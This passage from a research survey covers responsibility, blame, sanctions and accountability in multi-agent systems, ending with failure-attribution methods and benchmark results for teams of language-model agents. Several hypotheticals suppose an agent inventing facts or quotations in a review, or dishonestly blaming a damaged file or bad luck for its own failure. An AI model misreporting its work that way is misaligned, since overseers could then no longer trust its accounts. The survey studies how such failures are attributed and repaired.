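They recommend that agents generally choose a strategy of the last kind. Such a strategy always exists, so an agent with conflicting norms can follow this advice even when every available plan might violate one of them.

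At the junction, suppose the first car knows that the second has not yet crossed. If the first car moves while the second is still waiting to cross, it risks a collision that it could have avoided, in which case it would violate both norms. It risks only a failure to cross if it either waits throughout or waits until the second car has crossed and then moves. Both strategies minimise the worst regret, but waiting and then moving dominates waiting throughout, because it is equally safe and sometimes gets the car across. The two criteria together therefore lead the first car to let the second go first.

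But if the second car uses the same criteria, it also waits, and neither car crosses. The robots at the pillar have a similar problem, because their two choices have the same worst regret and neither dominates the other. Parker and colleagues discuss a table with this structure and conclude that it would be unfair to hold the agent responsible without considering its excuse. Considering the excuse makes attribution fairer, but it doesn't help the robots choose a direction.

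Minimising the worst regret can also lead to poor choices when one case is very unlikely. Suppose Anna's first strategy normally completes all five jobs, but completes only one if Ben does something extraordinary. Her second strategy normally completes two jobs, but completes all five if Ben does the extraordinary thing. The first has a worst regret of four jobs and the second has a worst regret of three, so under this rule Anna should choose the second, even though it nearly always does much worse. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that another non-dominated strategy may do better overall, but their model contains no probabilities, so an agent has no basis for preferring that strategy.

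### Weighing responsibility against reward

*Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) adds probabilities by using concurrent stochastic games, in which all agents choose an action at the same time and chance then determines the next state with known probabilities. The agents can see the current state and base their choices only on it, not on how they reached it. They may choose at random, for example by braking with a probability of 0.7.

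Mu and colleagues treat active and passive responsibility as matters of degree. An agent's degree of passive responsibility is the share of the total probability of avoiding the outcome that comes from cases where only that agent acts differently. In their example, two agents can each try to catch a ball, and they collide if both try. Suppose each tries with a probability of 1/2, and both do. Three of the four equally likely combinations avoid a collision. In one of these three, only the first agent acts differently, by holding back, so its degree of passive responsibility is 1/3.

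The agents then consider both reward and responsibility when choosing strategies. Mu and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no agent can do better by changing only its own. They also define a logic in which a designer can state requirements on probability, reward and responsibility, such as keeping an agent's degree of responsibility for a collision below 0.3. They prove that checking such statements and computing equilibria are both in PSPACE.

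In their 2026 paper, Mu and Najib criticise this way of measuring responsibility because it doesn't guarantee a fair attribution. They replace it with shares based on the Shapley value, as in the earlier example of two cars on a snowy road. They prove that the shares add up to the avoidable part of the outcome's probability, that agents with identical contributions get equal shares, and that an agent that makes no difference gets nothing. For example, if a car is certain to be late after turning left but has a 0.2 probability of being late after turning right, its responsibility for being late after turning left is 0.8.

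They also claim that if an outcome is avoidable, an agent's share of responsibility for it is never smaller than its share for a narrower outcome it includes. Their own example contradicts this. The car's responsibility for being "late after turning left" is 1, because turning right would have reduced the probability of that outcome to zero, but its responsibility for the broader outcome of being late is only 0.8. How a designer words a norm can therefore change how much responsibility an agent has for the same action.

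To combine responsibility with reward, Mu and Najib define an agent's utility as

expected reward − λ × degree of responsibility,

where λ is a weight that the designer chooses. The snowy road, where the first car is more likely than the second to stop if it brakes, shows how much can depend on this weight. Suppose that braking costs either car 20 credits in lost time, and that the cars care about a crash only through their responsibility for it. These credits are made up for illustration, but the shares follow from Mu and Najib's formula.

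| What the cars do | First car's share | Second car's share | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither brakes | 0.64 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Only the first brakes | 0 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Only the second brakes | 0.48 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both brake | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

With a weight of 20, neither car brakes and a crash is certain, because even the first car's share costs it at most 12.8 credits. With a weight of 100, the first car brakes because it would otherwise lose at least 48 credits. The second car then drives on, since its share costs only 8 credits. With a weight of 300, this share costs 24 credits and both cars brake.

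A natural choice for the weight is the harm a crash would do, in credits. If the first car brakes, the second car's share of 0.08 equals the increase in the probability of a crash when it drives on, so it would brake whenever the reduction in expected harm was worth more than the delay. The share does not always equal the change in probability. If the second car drives on, the first car reduces the probability of a crash by 0.8 when it brakes, but its share for not braking is only 0.64. For a harm of 30 credits, braking would prevent 24 credits of expected harm at a cost of 20, but the first car would drive on because its weighted share is only 19.2.

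Mu and Najib prove that their logic is also in PSPACE, and give a method for computing equilibria when the norm requires agents to reach or avoid a certain state. Both papers offer proofs and small worked examples, but neither tests its methods in a running system. Software exists for part of the task. In *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018), Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues compute equilibria for the same class of games with a tool called PRISM-games, which they have applied to network protocols and robot navigation. Their agents' goals concern probabilities and rewards, so a developer would have to add responsibility to them.

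An equilibrium doesn't solve the problem of the robots at the pillar either. "Both go left" and "both go right" are each stable, because a robot that changed sides alone would cause an accident. The robots still have to agree on one. A norm could settle the choice, but Mu, Najib and Oren leave normative systems outside the scope of their paper, and Mu and Najib mention combining them with responsibility as future work.

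## How normative systems use responsibility

The two robots carrying a table need a norm for which side of a pillar to pass on. Someone has to write that norm, and the system then has to judge violations, decide on sanctions and repair the damage. Responsibility matters at each step, although most researchers have studied only one or two steps at a time.

### Designing a law

Designers of norms usually try to rule out a bad outcome. In *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, Shi and Naumov (2025) also consider the weaker aim of ensuring that somebody is responsible if the outcome occurs. They define a law as a set of banned actions. A law is "useful" if the bad outcome never occurs when everyone obeys it. It is "gap-free" if it leaves no responsibility gap, meaning that at least one agent is responsible whenever the outcome occurs.

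In one example, three factories, a, b and c, must each dump waste into a river once every three days. If all three dump on the same day, the fish die. The factories can arrange their dumping in 27 ways, three of which kill the fish.

| Law | Lawful arrangements | Lawful arrangements that kill the fish | Useful | Gap-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each factory has its own fixed day | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
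| No dumping by a on day 1, b on day 2 or c on day 3 | 8 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| No dumping by a on day 1 or b on day 2 | 12 | 1 | No | Yes |
| No dumping by a on day 1 | 18 | 2 | No | Yes |
| No law | 27 | 3 | No | No |

An agent is legally responsible if it broke the law. When nobody broke the law, an agent is counterfactually responsible if it had a safe action, meaning a lawful action that would have prevented the outcome as long as the others also acted lawfully.

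Suppose the law bans only factory a from dumping on day 1. If all three factories dump on day 1, a is legally responsible. If all three dump on day 2, nobody has broken the law, but b and c are counterfactually responsible. Either could have dumped on day 1, which would have been safe because the law bans a from dumping that day. Without the ban, neither b nor c could have been sure of preventing the outcome by choosing a different day, so nobody would be responsible.

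Shi and Naumov prefer fewer bans because they leave the factories free to negotiate. With a single ban, the factories can adapt their dumping to their production, and if the negotiations fail, either b or c can still save the fish on its own. But the fish can also die without anyone breaking the law, and factory a is not responsible for this even though it dumped on the same day as the others. Being gap-free therefore does not make a law useful if the harm is irreversible. The single ban also relies on b and c caring about being responsible, and Shi and Naumov's model leaves out the agents' incentives.

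Finding a law with as few bans as possible can require a lot of computation. A useful law must ban at least one action in every combination of actions that leads to the bad outcome. Shi and Naumov prove that finding the smallest such set of bans is NP-hard, and that finding the smallest gap-free law is at least as hard. But a program can quickly check whether a given law is useful or gap-free, and whether any of its bans is unnecessary.

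A program can also quickly find a useful law with at most n times as many bans as necessary, where n is the number of agents. One simple method bans every action in each harmful combination that is still lawful. For the three factories, this produces nine bans, which stop every factory from dumping at all, although three bans are enough. The program can then remove unnecessary bans one at a time until three remain. In other examples, the result may have more bans than the smallest law, even though none of the remaining bans is unnecessary. Shi and Naumov show that no fast method can guarantee a ratio better than n, assuming an unproved conjecture in complexity theory.

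These results cover agents that each act once, at the same time. They also assume a complete list of the harmful combinations, which can be very long if there are many agents. A law in this model bans an action for everyone who could perform it. This works for the robots at the pillar, because banning going right prevents the accident. But if two robots had to choose different sides, the only useful law would ban both sides for both robots. As Shi and Naumov note about a similar game, the designer would have to treat each robot's actions as separate and ban each robot from a different side.

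### Judging a move against a prescribed one

A norm can change who is responsible for an outcome even if everyone acts as before. In *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) propose a measure for traffic with this property. Many tests of causation compare what happened with what would have happened if an agent had not acted. But a car on a road is always acting, since even stopping affects other cars. The measure therefore compares the car's move with the move the norm prescribes. The prescribed moves must not lead to a collision if every car follows the norm.

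The idea is that an agent bears some responsibility for another agent's situation if it leaves the other fewer safe moves. Let nⱼ be the number of moves that agent j can make without a collision, given what the others actually do. Let nⱼ* be the number it would have if agent i had made its prescribed move instead. The feasible action-space reduction, or FeAR, of i on j is

(nⱼ* − nⱼ) / nⱼ*,

limited to values between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that i left j no safe move at all. A negative value means that i gave j more room than the norm required.

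George and colleagues test the measure in a simulated grid, where each agent can stay in its cell or move up to four cells in any of four directions. In one case, car 1 is to the left of car 2 in a lane. Car 2 has six safe moves if car 1 stays where it is, seven if car 1 moves one cell left and five if car 1 moves one cell right. Car 1 has four safe moves if car 2 stays, three if car 2 moves left and five if car 2 moves right.

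The table shows each car's FeAR on the other under two norms that George and colleagues consider. The values for the second norm follow from the same counts.

| What the cars do | Norm: stay | Norm: move one cell right |
|---|---|---|
| Move apart | Car 1: −0.17; car 2: −0.25 | Car 1: −0.40; car 2: 0 |
| Both move right | Car 1: 0.17; car 2: −0.25 | Both 0 |
| Move towards each other and collide | Car 1: 0.17; car 2: 0.25 | Car 1: 0; car 2: 0.40 |

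If the norm is to stay, both cars have some responsibility when they collide. If the norm is to keep moving right, as in a lane where cars may not stop, only car 2 is responsible, because it drove against the traffic.

The measure doesn't depend on whether a collision occurs. If both cars move right under the norm to stay, car 1 has a value of 0.17 even though they don't collide. FeAR is therefore better understood as a measure of how much an agent restricts other agents' safe moves than as a measure of blame for an accident. It also counts every safe move equally, so losing the only way off the road counts no more than losing one of several similar moves.

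An agent that makes its prescribed move always has a value of zero, so the choice of norm is very important. George and colleagues mention an automated car that brakes suddenly to avoid a child, causing the car behind to hit it. If the prescribed move were always to keep driving, braking could make the automated car responsible for restricting the car behind. The designer therefore has to prescribe braking whenever a child is in the road.

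George and colleagues criticize an earlier approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which holds a car responsible if it departs from the "proper response" to a situation. They object that human drivers may not know the proper response or be able to carry it out. But FeAR also assumes that all agents know their prescribed moves, so it has a similar weakness in mixed traffic.

FeAR also has a responsibility gap. If two pedestrians block the same moves, those moves would remain blocked if either one stood still, so both pedestrians have a value of zero. Similarly, none of the three men pushing the car off the cliff was passively responsible. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* by replacing the moves of a whole group with the prescribed ones. In their example, a robot crosses the path of several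 pedestrians. The robot alone takes no safe moves away from one of them, but the robot and another pedestrian together take away two.

Their algorithm sorts the agents that restrict someone's movement into tiers. Agents that have an influence alone, or as part of a group in which no member has one alone, rank above agents whose influence depends on what others are already doing. The researchers simulated three intersection scenarios, each with eight agents and 250 cases. The importance of group effects varied with how the agents moved and how close together they were. Each agent faces 127 possible groups of other agents, and this number roughly doubles with each additional agent, so the method may become slow in a crowd.

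Another extension, *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), replaces the grid with continuous movement. It also outlines a way for vehicles to use FeAR when they plan their motion, which is a form of responsibility anticipation.

### Blame under a contract

*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) derives blame directly from a norm, instead of using the norm as a baseline for measuring influence. It considers two parties who are bound by a contract and act at the same time. An action succeeds only if both parties attempt it or, in cases such as charging a battery, if one attempts it and the other allows it. The table gives the rules for two robots that must cooperate to lift a package.

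| Norm for robot 0 | What happens | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| It must lift | It doesn't try | Robot 0 |
| It must lift | It tries, but robot 1 doesn't help | Robot 1 |
| It must not lift | Both robots lift | Robot 0 |
| It may lift | It tries, but robot 1 doesn't help | Robot 1 |

In the first row, neither robot tries, so each has guaranteed that the package stays on the floor and both are actively responsible. The contract nevertheless blames only robot 0. Kharraz and colleagues reason that robot 1 has no duty to help with something that robot 0 isn't attempting. This is a sensible way to settle cases where each agent could point to the other's failure, as long as the contract gives the leading role to the right agent.

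A contract can also require a second attempt if the first fails. Suppose such a contract requires the robot that detects a package to lift it. Robot 0 detects a package and tries to lift it, but robot 1 doesn't help. If the same thing happens on the second attempt, robot 1 is to blame. But if neither robot tries the second time, robot 0 is to blame for the final failure because the new obligation is also its own, and robot 1 avoids blame even though it never helped.

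The designer could prevent this by giving the second obligation to whichever robot caused the first failure. Kharraz and colleagues also define a "mistake score", which counts the norms each party has broken, including violations the parties later repaired. The score distinguishes a robot that always helps from one that helps only when it gets a second chance.

Sometimes the parties violate the contract and neither is to blame. According to Kharraz and colleagues, this happens only if the contract contains a clause that nobody can satisfy or conflicting norms, such as ones that require and forbid the same action at the same moment. Such a responsibility gap is a sign that the contract needs correcting. Both parties can also be to blame, for example if robot 0 neglects one obligation while robot 1 refuses to help with another.

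Kharraz and colleagues describe how a program can turn a contract into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that tracks which norms still apply. The program can combine the automaton with models of the two parties to check in advance whether they could violate the contract and who would be to blame. The automaton is usually small, but it can grow exponentially if the contract contains complicated conditions about sequences of events. Kharraz and colleagues prove the method correct, but they assume that both parties know the contract, and they leave systems with more than two parties to future work.

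### Deciding whether to sanction

When only one party to a contract is blamed, it is usually clear whom to sanction. In larger systems, several agents may be responsible in different senses. In their 2021 paper on different forms of responsibility, Yazdanpanah and colleagues distinguish four statuses by the conditions an agent or group must meet.

| Status | Could have avoided the outcome | Had the necessary knowledge | Had been given the task | Broke a norm with a sanction |
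|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Required | | | |
| Blameworthy | Required | Required | | |
| Accountable | Required | Required | Required | |
| Sanctionable | Required | Required | | Required |

For accountability, the outcome is that the agent's task remains undone. Their summary of the conditions, unlike their definition in words, also requires knowledge.

An agent can be accountable for an outcome without being sanctionable for it. Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe a vehicle that has to collect a passenger by a deadline but arrives late because it must wait for a pedestrian. By their definition, it is accountable for the delay because it could have arrived on time by driving on. It is not sanctionable unless a norm attaches a sanction to lateness. It would have been sanctionable if it had knowingly hit the pedestrian.

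It seems harsh to call the vehicle accountable when its only alternative was to endanger someone. Under Shi and Naumov's test, a safe action must be lawful, which suggests a remedy. If the vehicle could meet the deadline only by breaking a more important norm, the system could treat it as unable to do its task.

The knowledge condition also needs to be more precise. Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss two cars that crash at a junction. They first say that a car may not be blameworthy if it misjudged the other's speed and so did not know that driving on would cause a crash. They later call both cars blameworthy because each could have stopped, and stopping would have prevented a crash in every situation the car couldn't distinguish from the real one. This second standard, like the earlier definitions of responsibility for taking risks, doesn't require a car to have known that its choice was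 dangerous. If fines depend on blameworthiness, a designer has to choose between the two standards.

Sanctionability also does not solve the problem of the helpful bystander. If reviewer A knew that reading B's papers would prevent the authors' long wait, A would be sanctionable for that wait unless the norm states who may be sanctioned.

Someone also has to decide whether to apply a sanction. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, give this decision to the agents themselves, because a central authority becomes impractical in very large systems. They use an earlier model that divides the work into five capabilities:

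- The detector notices actions that a norm covers.
- The evaluator decides whether an action broke a norm and which sanction, if any, is appropriate.
- The executor applies the sanction.
- The controller checks whether the sanction worked.
- The legislator revises the norms and sanctions.

The evaluator can use the record of earlier sanctions and their effects, so two violations of the same norm can have different consequences. A sanction can also be a reward for complying with a norm.

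Yan and colleagues extend a programming language for norms to separate the sanction rules from the norms. In their example, an agent called Alice must achieve a goal within three seconds. If it fails and isn't in an emergency, a sanction rule creates a fine of 20. This activates another norm, which obliges an agent called Bob to apply the fine, multiplied by ten, within two seconds. If Bob doesn't, a further rule orders Bob's removal from the system.

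The emergency exception works as an excuse, and a designer could put a formal test of responsibility in the same part of the rule. The rule could, for example, create the fine only if Alice had a strategy that it knew would achieve the goal. The example also shows that applying a sanction creates a new task, for which another agent must be responsible. No norm in the example obliges anyone to remove Bob, so the designer would have to add one or rely on the system to do it.

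Yan and colleagues build their design on JaCaMo, a platform for multi-agent systems, and illustrate the design with a case study in industrial production. *RV4JaCa* (2022) explains that JaCaMo combines three older tools: Jason for programming agents, CArtAgO for their environment, and Moise for organizations with roles and goals.

### Reporting a failure to an agent that can repair it

Sanctions may discourage future violations, but they do not repair what has gone wrong. In *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio criticize agent organizations for having no systematic way to recover. If an agent in a Moise organization fails to meet an obligation, the organization keeps issuing the same obligation to that agent, which is pointless if the agent can't do anything about the cause of the failure.

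Their solution is to record who must explain a failure to whom. They write A(x, y, r, u) to mean that agent x is accountable to agent y for condition u once condition r holds. Agent y may then ask x for an account of u, and x must provide it. Being accountable for u doesn't oblige x to achieve it. A separate statement, R(x, q), means that x accepts responsibility for bringing about q, either directly or through another agent.

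They consider an organization well specified if an appropriate acceptance of responsibility supports every accountability, a property they call "fitting". The designer also lists exceptional events and connects each to the normal events it prevents. Whenever an exception affects something an agent is accountable for, the organization asks that agent for an account by default, so the other party doesn't have to discover the problem first.

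Baldoni and colleagues describe this process only in general terms, but it applies easily to the workshop committee. Suppose reviewer B has accepted responsibility for its reviews and is accountable to the chair for sending them once it has its papers, but one of the files turns out to be damaged.

1. The chair assigns the papers. From then on, it may ask B for an account of the reviews.
2. B tries to open the damaged file and fails. The designer has listed "file unreadable" as an exception that prevents B from sending a review.
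3. The organization asks B for an account, and B reports the damaged file to the chair.
4. The chair asks the author for a new copy and sends it to B.
5. If the chair can't get a new copy, it passes the account on to an agent to which it is itself accountable, such as the workshop's organizer.

A system that only enforced norms might have fined B or repeated the request for a review. Here the chair learns what went wrong without first deciding whether B was blameworthy.

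Baldoni and colleagues compare their approach to the actor model in programming, where a component that can't handle an error reports it to the component that created it. Independent agents have no such creator to report to, so the accountability relation has to specify who should receive the report.

The approach depends on what the designer foresaw and on what the agents are willing to disclose. An exception missing from the list doesn't trigger a request, although the chair can still ask B for an account. An agent that has crashed can't explain anything, and a dishonest one might blame a damaged file for its own delay. Baldoni and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's acceptance of responsibility is only a declaration and doesn't verify that the agent will behave correctly. The report may also go through the whole chain without reaching anyone who can solve the problem.

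They call these results preliminary. The later *Robustness Based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, which Tedeschi (2021) wrote with the same three researchers, treats accountability as a way for organizations to gather feedback and pass it to agents that can act on it. Cranefield and Oren report that the group has also shown how agents can combine accounts of small tasks into an account of a larger one, and has implemented its approach as an extension of JaCaMo.

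The group's protocol for joining an organization addresses the problem of agents that can't do their tasks. According to Cranefield and Oren, an agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and it may state beforehand what resources it needs. For example, a sub-reviewer could insist on an account on the workshop's website before agreeing to review a paper. But an agent that asks for too little and accepts an impossible goal is accountable for the failure, even if it didn't know the goal was impossible. This gives agents a reason to check what a task requires, but it is hard on those that had no way to find out.

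### Agents that give and demand accounts

Baldoni and colleagues design for organizations whose agents are fairly similar and share a view of the task, so a single report is usually enough. Cranefield and Oren want agents with different owners, as well as people, to hold one another to account even if they disagree about the facts or the norms. They adopt a three-phase process from research on public administration, in which an agent gives an account of what it did, the other party questions it, and that party then reaches a judgment. The judgment may include a sanction, compensation, a correction of the error or a change to prevent the same failure.

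They illustrate this with an invented earthquake. A robot carrying supplies gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and runs into an obstacle that isn't on its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the injured people waiting for them get much worse. The human operator asks the supply robot why it didn't request a new aerial map. The robot answers that a norm allowed such requests only for missions above a certain priority whose map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old.

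The robot had complied with its norms, so the operator changes the norm, reducing the age limit for maps to one hour. The operator also sends a drone with supplies and orders more frequent mapping. The mapping drones make time for this by postponing maintenance checks, and a few days later several drones stop working because of the postponed checks. The operator's supervisor finds that the operator hadn't consulted a technician, and introduces a norm that requires this in future.

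In this story, asking for an account reveals a badly designed norm that a search for a norm-breaking agent would have missed. The story also shows how a hasty repair can cause the next failure. But Cranefield and Oren made up the events, so the story doesn't show that real agents could give such useful answers or that an operator would draw the right conclusions from them.

They identify several problems that researchers would have to solve first. While it works, an agent must decide what to record before it knows what anyone will ask. If it keeps too little, it can't answer, but a full record may reveal private information about its other tasks. A person couldn't read the entire record, so the agent has to select the relevant parts. The questioner may also want to know what would have happened under a different norm or plan. Finally, the agents need a protocol for asking and answering such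 questions.

The other party also has to decide whether a failure justifies an inquiry. If a taxi driver promises a journey of 20 to 30 minutes and takes 25, the passenger has no reason to complain that it could have taken 20. If the taxi arrives 31 minutes late and the passenger misses an expensive flight, an inquiry may be worth the trouble. Cranefield and Oren suggest judging agents by whether they met an acceptable standard instead of whether they did the best possible thing. This would excuse some agents that are passively responsible, but somebody would have to set the standard and revise it as conditions change.

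An agent might also blame bad luck for every failure. People deal with this partly by asking whether someone followed best practice, such as building storm drains that can handle a flood expected once in 20 years. Cranefield and Oren leave open how to represent best practice and how agents should update it. They also leave the attribution of responsibility to existing research, so anyone who builds such agents still has to choose a definition of responsibility.

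### What researchers have built

Working software exists for some of the steps, but several of the proposals are only specifications.

| Step | Work | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Designing norms | Shi and Naumov | Algorithms and proofs |
| Judging | George and colleagues | Grid simulations with public code |
| Judging | Kharraz and colleagues | A formal language, a method for checking contracts, and proofs |
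| Deciding on sanctions | Yazdanpanah and colleagues | Informal definitions and examples |
| Deciding on sanctions | Yan and colleagues | A programming language and agent design based on JaCaMo, with a case study |
| Reporting and repair | Baldoni and colleagues | A specification, with a later extension of JaCaMo |
| Giving and demanding accounts | Cranefield and Oren | A research agenda with an invented scenario |

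The two JaCaMo-based projects come closest to a working organization, but in both, agents are responsible because of duties they have or accept. Neither project's language for norms or accounts includes a test of what an agent could have prevented. George and colleagues calculate what would have happened if an agent had moved differently, but only for simulated movement over short periods.

Cranefield and Oren propose a shared testbed for comparing methods. It would simulate a complex task such as the earthquake rescue. Researchers could test one ability at a time while scripting the rest, such as whether an agent's account correctly explains what it did, whether two agents notice that their models of the world differ, or whether an agent chooses an effective remedy. Later tests would cover the whole process. The agents would begin with norms and plans that work well. As the environment became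 harder and the organization's goals changed, they would have to use accountability to maintain or improve the organization's performance.

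## Responsibility in systems of language-model agents

Applying active, passive or contributive responsibility requires knowing what each agent could have done and what would have happened as a result. In a formal model, the designer supplies this information. An agent built on a large language model acts by generating text, and nobody can list all the messages it might have sent or look up exactly what information it had.

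Passive responsibility can apply too easily to language-model agents, because a language model can generate any string of words. If a team of such agents answers a question wrongly, many of its members could have prevented the error by sending the right answer. But an agent that could not have worked out the answer is in the same position as the agent at the locked safe. To be useful, a verdict must be based only on the alternatives that the agent could have found with the information it had.

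Language-model agents also make it easier to find out why an agent did nothing. When reviewer B sends no reviews and the chair does nothing, the log doesn't show whether the chair was waiting for them or idle. If the chair is a language model and someone has saved its state, a developer can give it the missing reviews and see what it does. The chair may react differently each time, so the developer has to repeat the test and estimate the probability that it acts.

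### Finding the agent and the step

Early experiments relied on reading logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 teams of language-model agents. The teams were trying to answer questions that required web searches and other tools. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed, and have up to 130 steps. For each failure, three experts agreed on the responsible agent and the step where it made its mistake.

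Let Z(τ) = 1 mean that the run τ failed. A mistake by agent i at step t is "decisive" if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0,

where τ^(i,t) is a run in which the earlier steps stay the same, agent i acts correctly at step t, and everyone adjusts the later steps so that they are correct too. If there are several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts.

Like passive responsibility, this definition is counterfactual, but it allows later agents' actions to change. Suppose B invents a fact in its review, the chair later miscounts the scores, and either error alone would have led to the wrong decision. Neither agent is passively responsible, since the other's error was enough. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, B is responsible, because in the imagined run where B's review is corrected, the chair also counts the scores correctly.

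The labels come from expert judgment, not from a counterfactual test. The experts read the logs and checked the websites the agents had visited, but the paper doesn't describe rerunning any team with the mistake corrected. In their guide, Zhang and colleagues told the experts to choose the agent that was directly responsible "in your mind". If several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to choose the one with the most serious mistake, which need not be the earliest. If no mistake was obvious, they still had to choose an agent. The labels therefore exclude responsibility gaps and diffusion of responsibility by design. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion.

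Zhang and colleagues then used a language model, GPT-4o, as a judge and compared three methods. The judge read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half that seemed to contain the error. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the experts when it was also given the correct answer to the team's question.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, short logs | Step, Magentic-One |
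|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Halving | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

When Zhang and colleagues averaged these results with those for a judge that didn't know the answer, the best methods found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, tested on the Magentic-One logs, named the right agent in 59.77% of cases but the right step in only 6.90%. This difference matters for sanctions and repair, because a system that relied on this judge would often fine the right agent for the wrong act.

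### Better scores and disputed labels

Later methods do better on the same 184 failures. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that AgenTracer, a small model trained for this task, finds the agent in 63.6% of cases and the step in 32.1%.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, reach similar figures on 220 new failures. Their logs also record the input each agent received, which is evidence of what it could have known when it acted. They estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures without this information. Their best method reruns the system from suspicious steps and finds the agent in 66.7% of cases and the step in 33.3%. A similar method without reruns reaches 65.9% and 30.3%. Also removing the inputs and the system description lowers these figures to 54% and 17%.

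Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues define the responsible step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If we treat each step as a separate agent, this is a special case of contributive responsibility, because the steps up to and including that one guarantee the failure and the earlier ones alone do not. Taken literally, the definition would often select a very late step, since a language model might always recover by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore also consider roles. If B invents a fact and the chair, who is supposed to check reviews, misses the error, they hold the chair responsible, whereas Zhang and colleagues' definition selects B. Developers would want to fix both agents, so naming only one leaves out useful information.

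*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) dropped the requirement of a single culprit. Three experts marked every step they judged to have contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, while 56.1% were marked by just one. Experts can disagree because they have different ideas of the correct plan. For instance, one may expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code.

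In and colleagues had language models rank the steps and scored how well each ranking matched the experts' marks, with 1 as a perfect score. The best model scored 0.44 on logs from human-designed teams, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter logs, where a random ranking scored 0.31. They conclude that earlier results were poor because of the assumption that each failure has a single culprit, not because of the models' abilities. This goes too far, because a ranking can score well without identifying the step that caused a failure, and some disagreement between experts may be error. The results do show that a judge that disagrees with one expert isn't necessarily wrong.

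Another way to get reliable labels is to cause the failures deliberately. The makers of Who&When Pro inserted errors into successful runs and, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, kept only the errors that turned success into failure. These labels therefore pass a counterfactual test. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserting errors can leave traces that reveal where the error is. In one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 logs. Judges trained on these logs found at least 99.7% of the errors. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1, without such training, found only 58.8% of the errors before the reasoning was added, but its accuracy fell by just 4 points afterward.

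Xu and Gao also examined Aegis, a benchmark in which the task is to identify all the faulty agents in a conversation. A program that blamed every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. GPT-4.1 was much better at naming exactly the right agents, with 20.7% against 1.5%. A designer who chooses a judge by its partial-credit score could therefore end up with one that blames every agent.

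Performance on long logs from real use may be worse still. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a test on 143 such logs, in which a GPT-4o judge never found the exact step that people had marked, though it came within two steps in 18% of cases. The judge received only each step's name, status and attributes. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones may do better, but newer models do not always score higher. On the logs with inserted errors, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57.2%, slightly below GPT-4.1.

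### Rerunning the failure

Some researchers test a suspected cause by changing it and running the agents again. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model suggests small corrections to a step, and a program inserts each one and reruns the later steps. If the team then succeeds, the step counts as responsible for the failure. Where the program can't rerun the steps, a model predicts the result, so the counterfactual again depends on judgement.

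A rerun may succeed by luck, so *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes a control in which the agent repeats its original action and continues from there. If, hypothetically, the agent succeeds in 70% of reruns after a correction and 60% after repeating the original action, the correction made little difference. The method works only if a program can restore the environment exactly, which is impossible once an agent has sent emails to real people.

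These tests keep the earlier steps fixed and let the later agents react. They are closest to De Giacomo and colleagues' version of passive responsibility, which holds the others' strategies fixed instead of their actions. The tests can miss redundant causes. If two agents each make an error that is enough to cause failure, correcting only one error may not change the result. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses such interactions by estimating Shapley values for the steps.

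It also matters which alternative the agent's choice is compared with. In CausalFlow, the model that suggests corrections is given information about how the run failed, so it may suggest something that the agent had no reason to consider. Causal Agent Replay instead lets the same agent choose again at the same step. If the agent often chooses better, this is some evidence that it could have avoided the mistake with the information it had.

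Zhang, Chen, In, Xu and their colleagues all examine failures that have already happened. They don't test responsibility anticipation (whether an agent can predict what it would be responsible for) or whether an agent does less when others could act. Researchers could test both by giving an agent the same task with different numbers of capable teammates, asking it for a prediction before it acts, and comparing the prediction with the results of reruns.

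### Authority and liability along a chain

A designer can decide in advance who will answer for a failure, instead of investigating each one. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose rules for chains in which agents, and sometimes people, pass tasks to one another. Suppose the chair assigns a review to B, B passes it to sub-reviewer C, and C invents a quotation.

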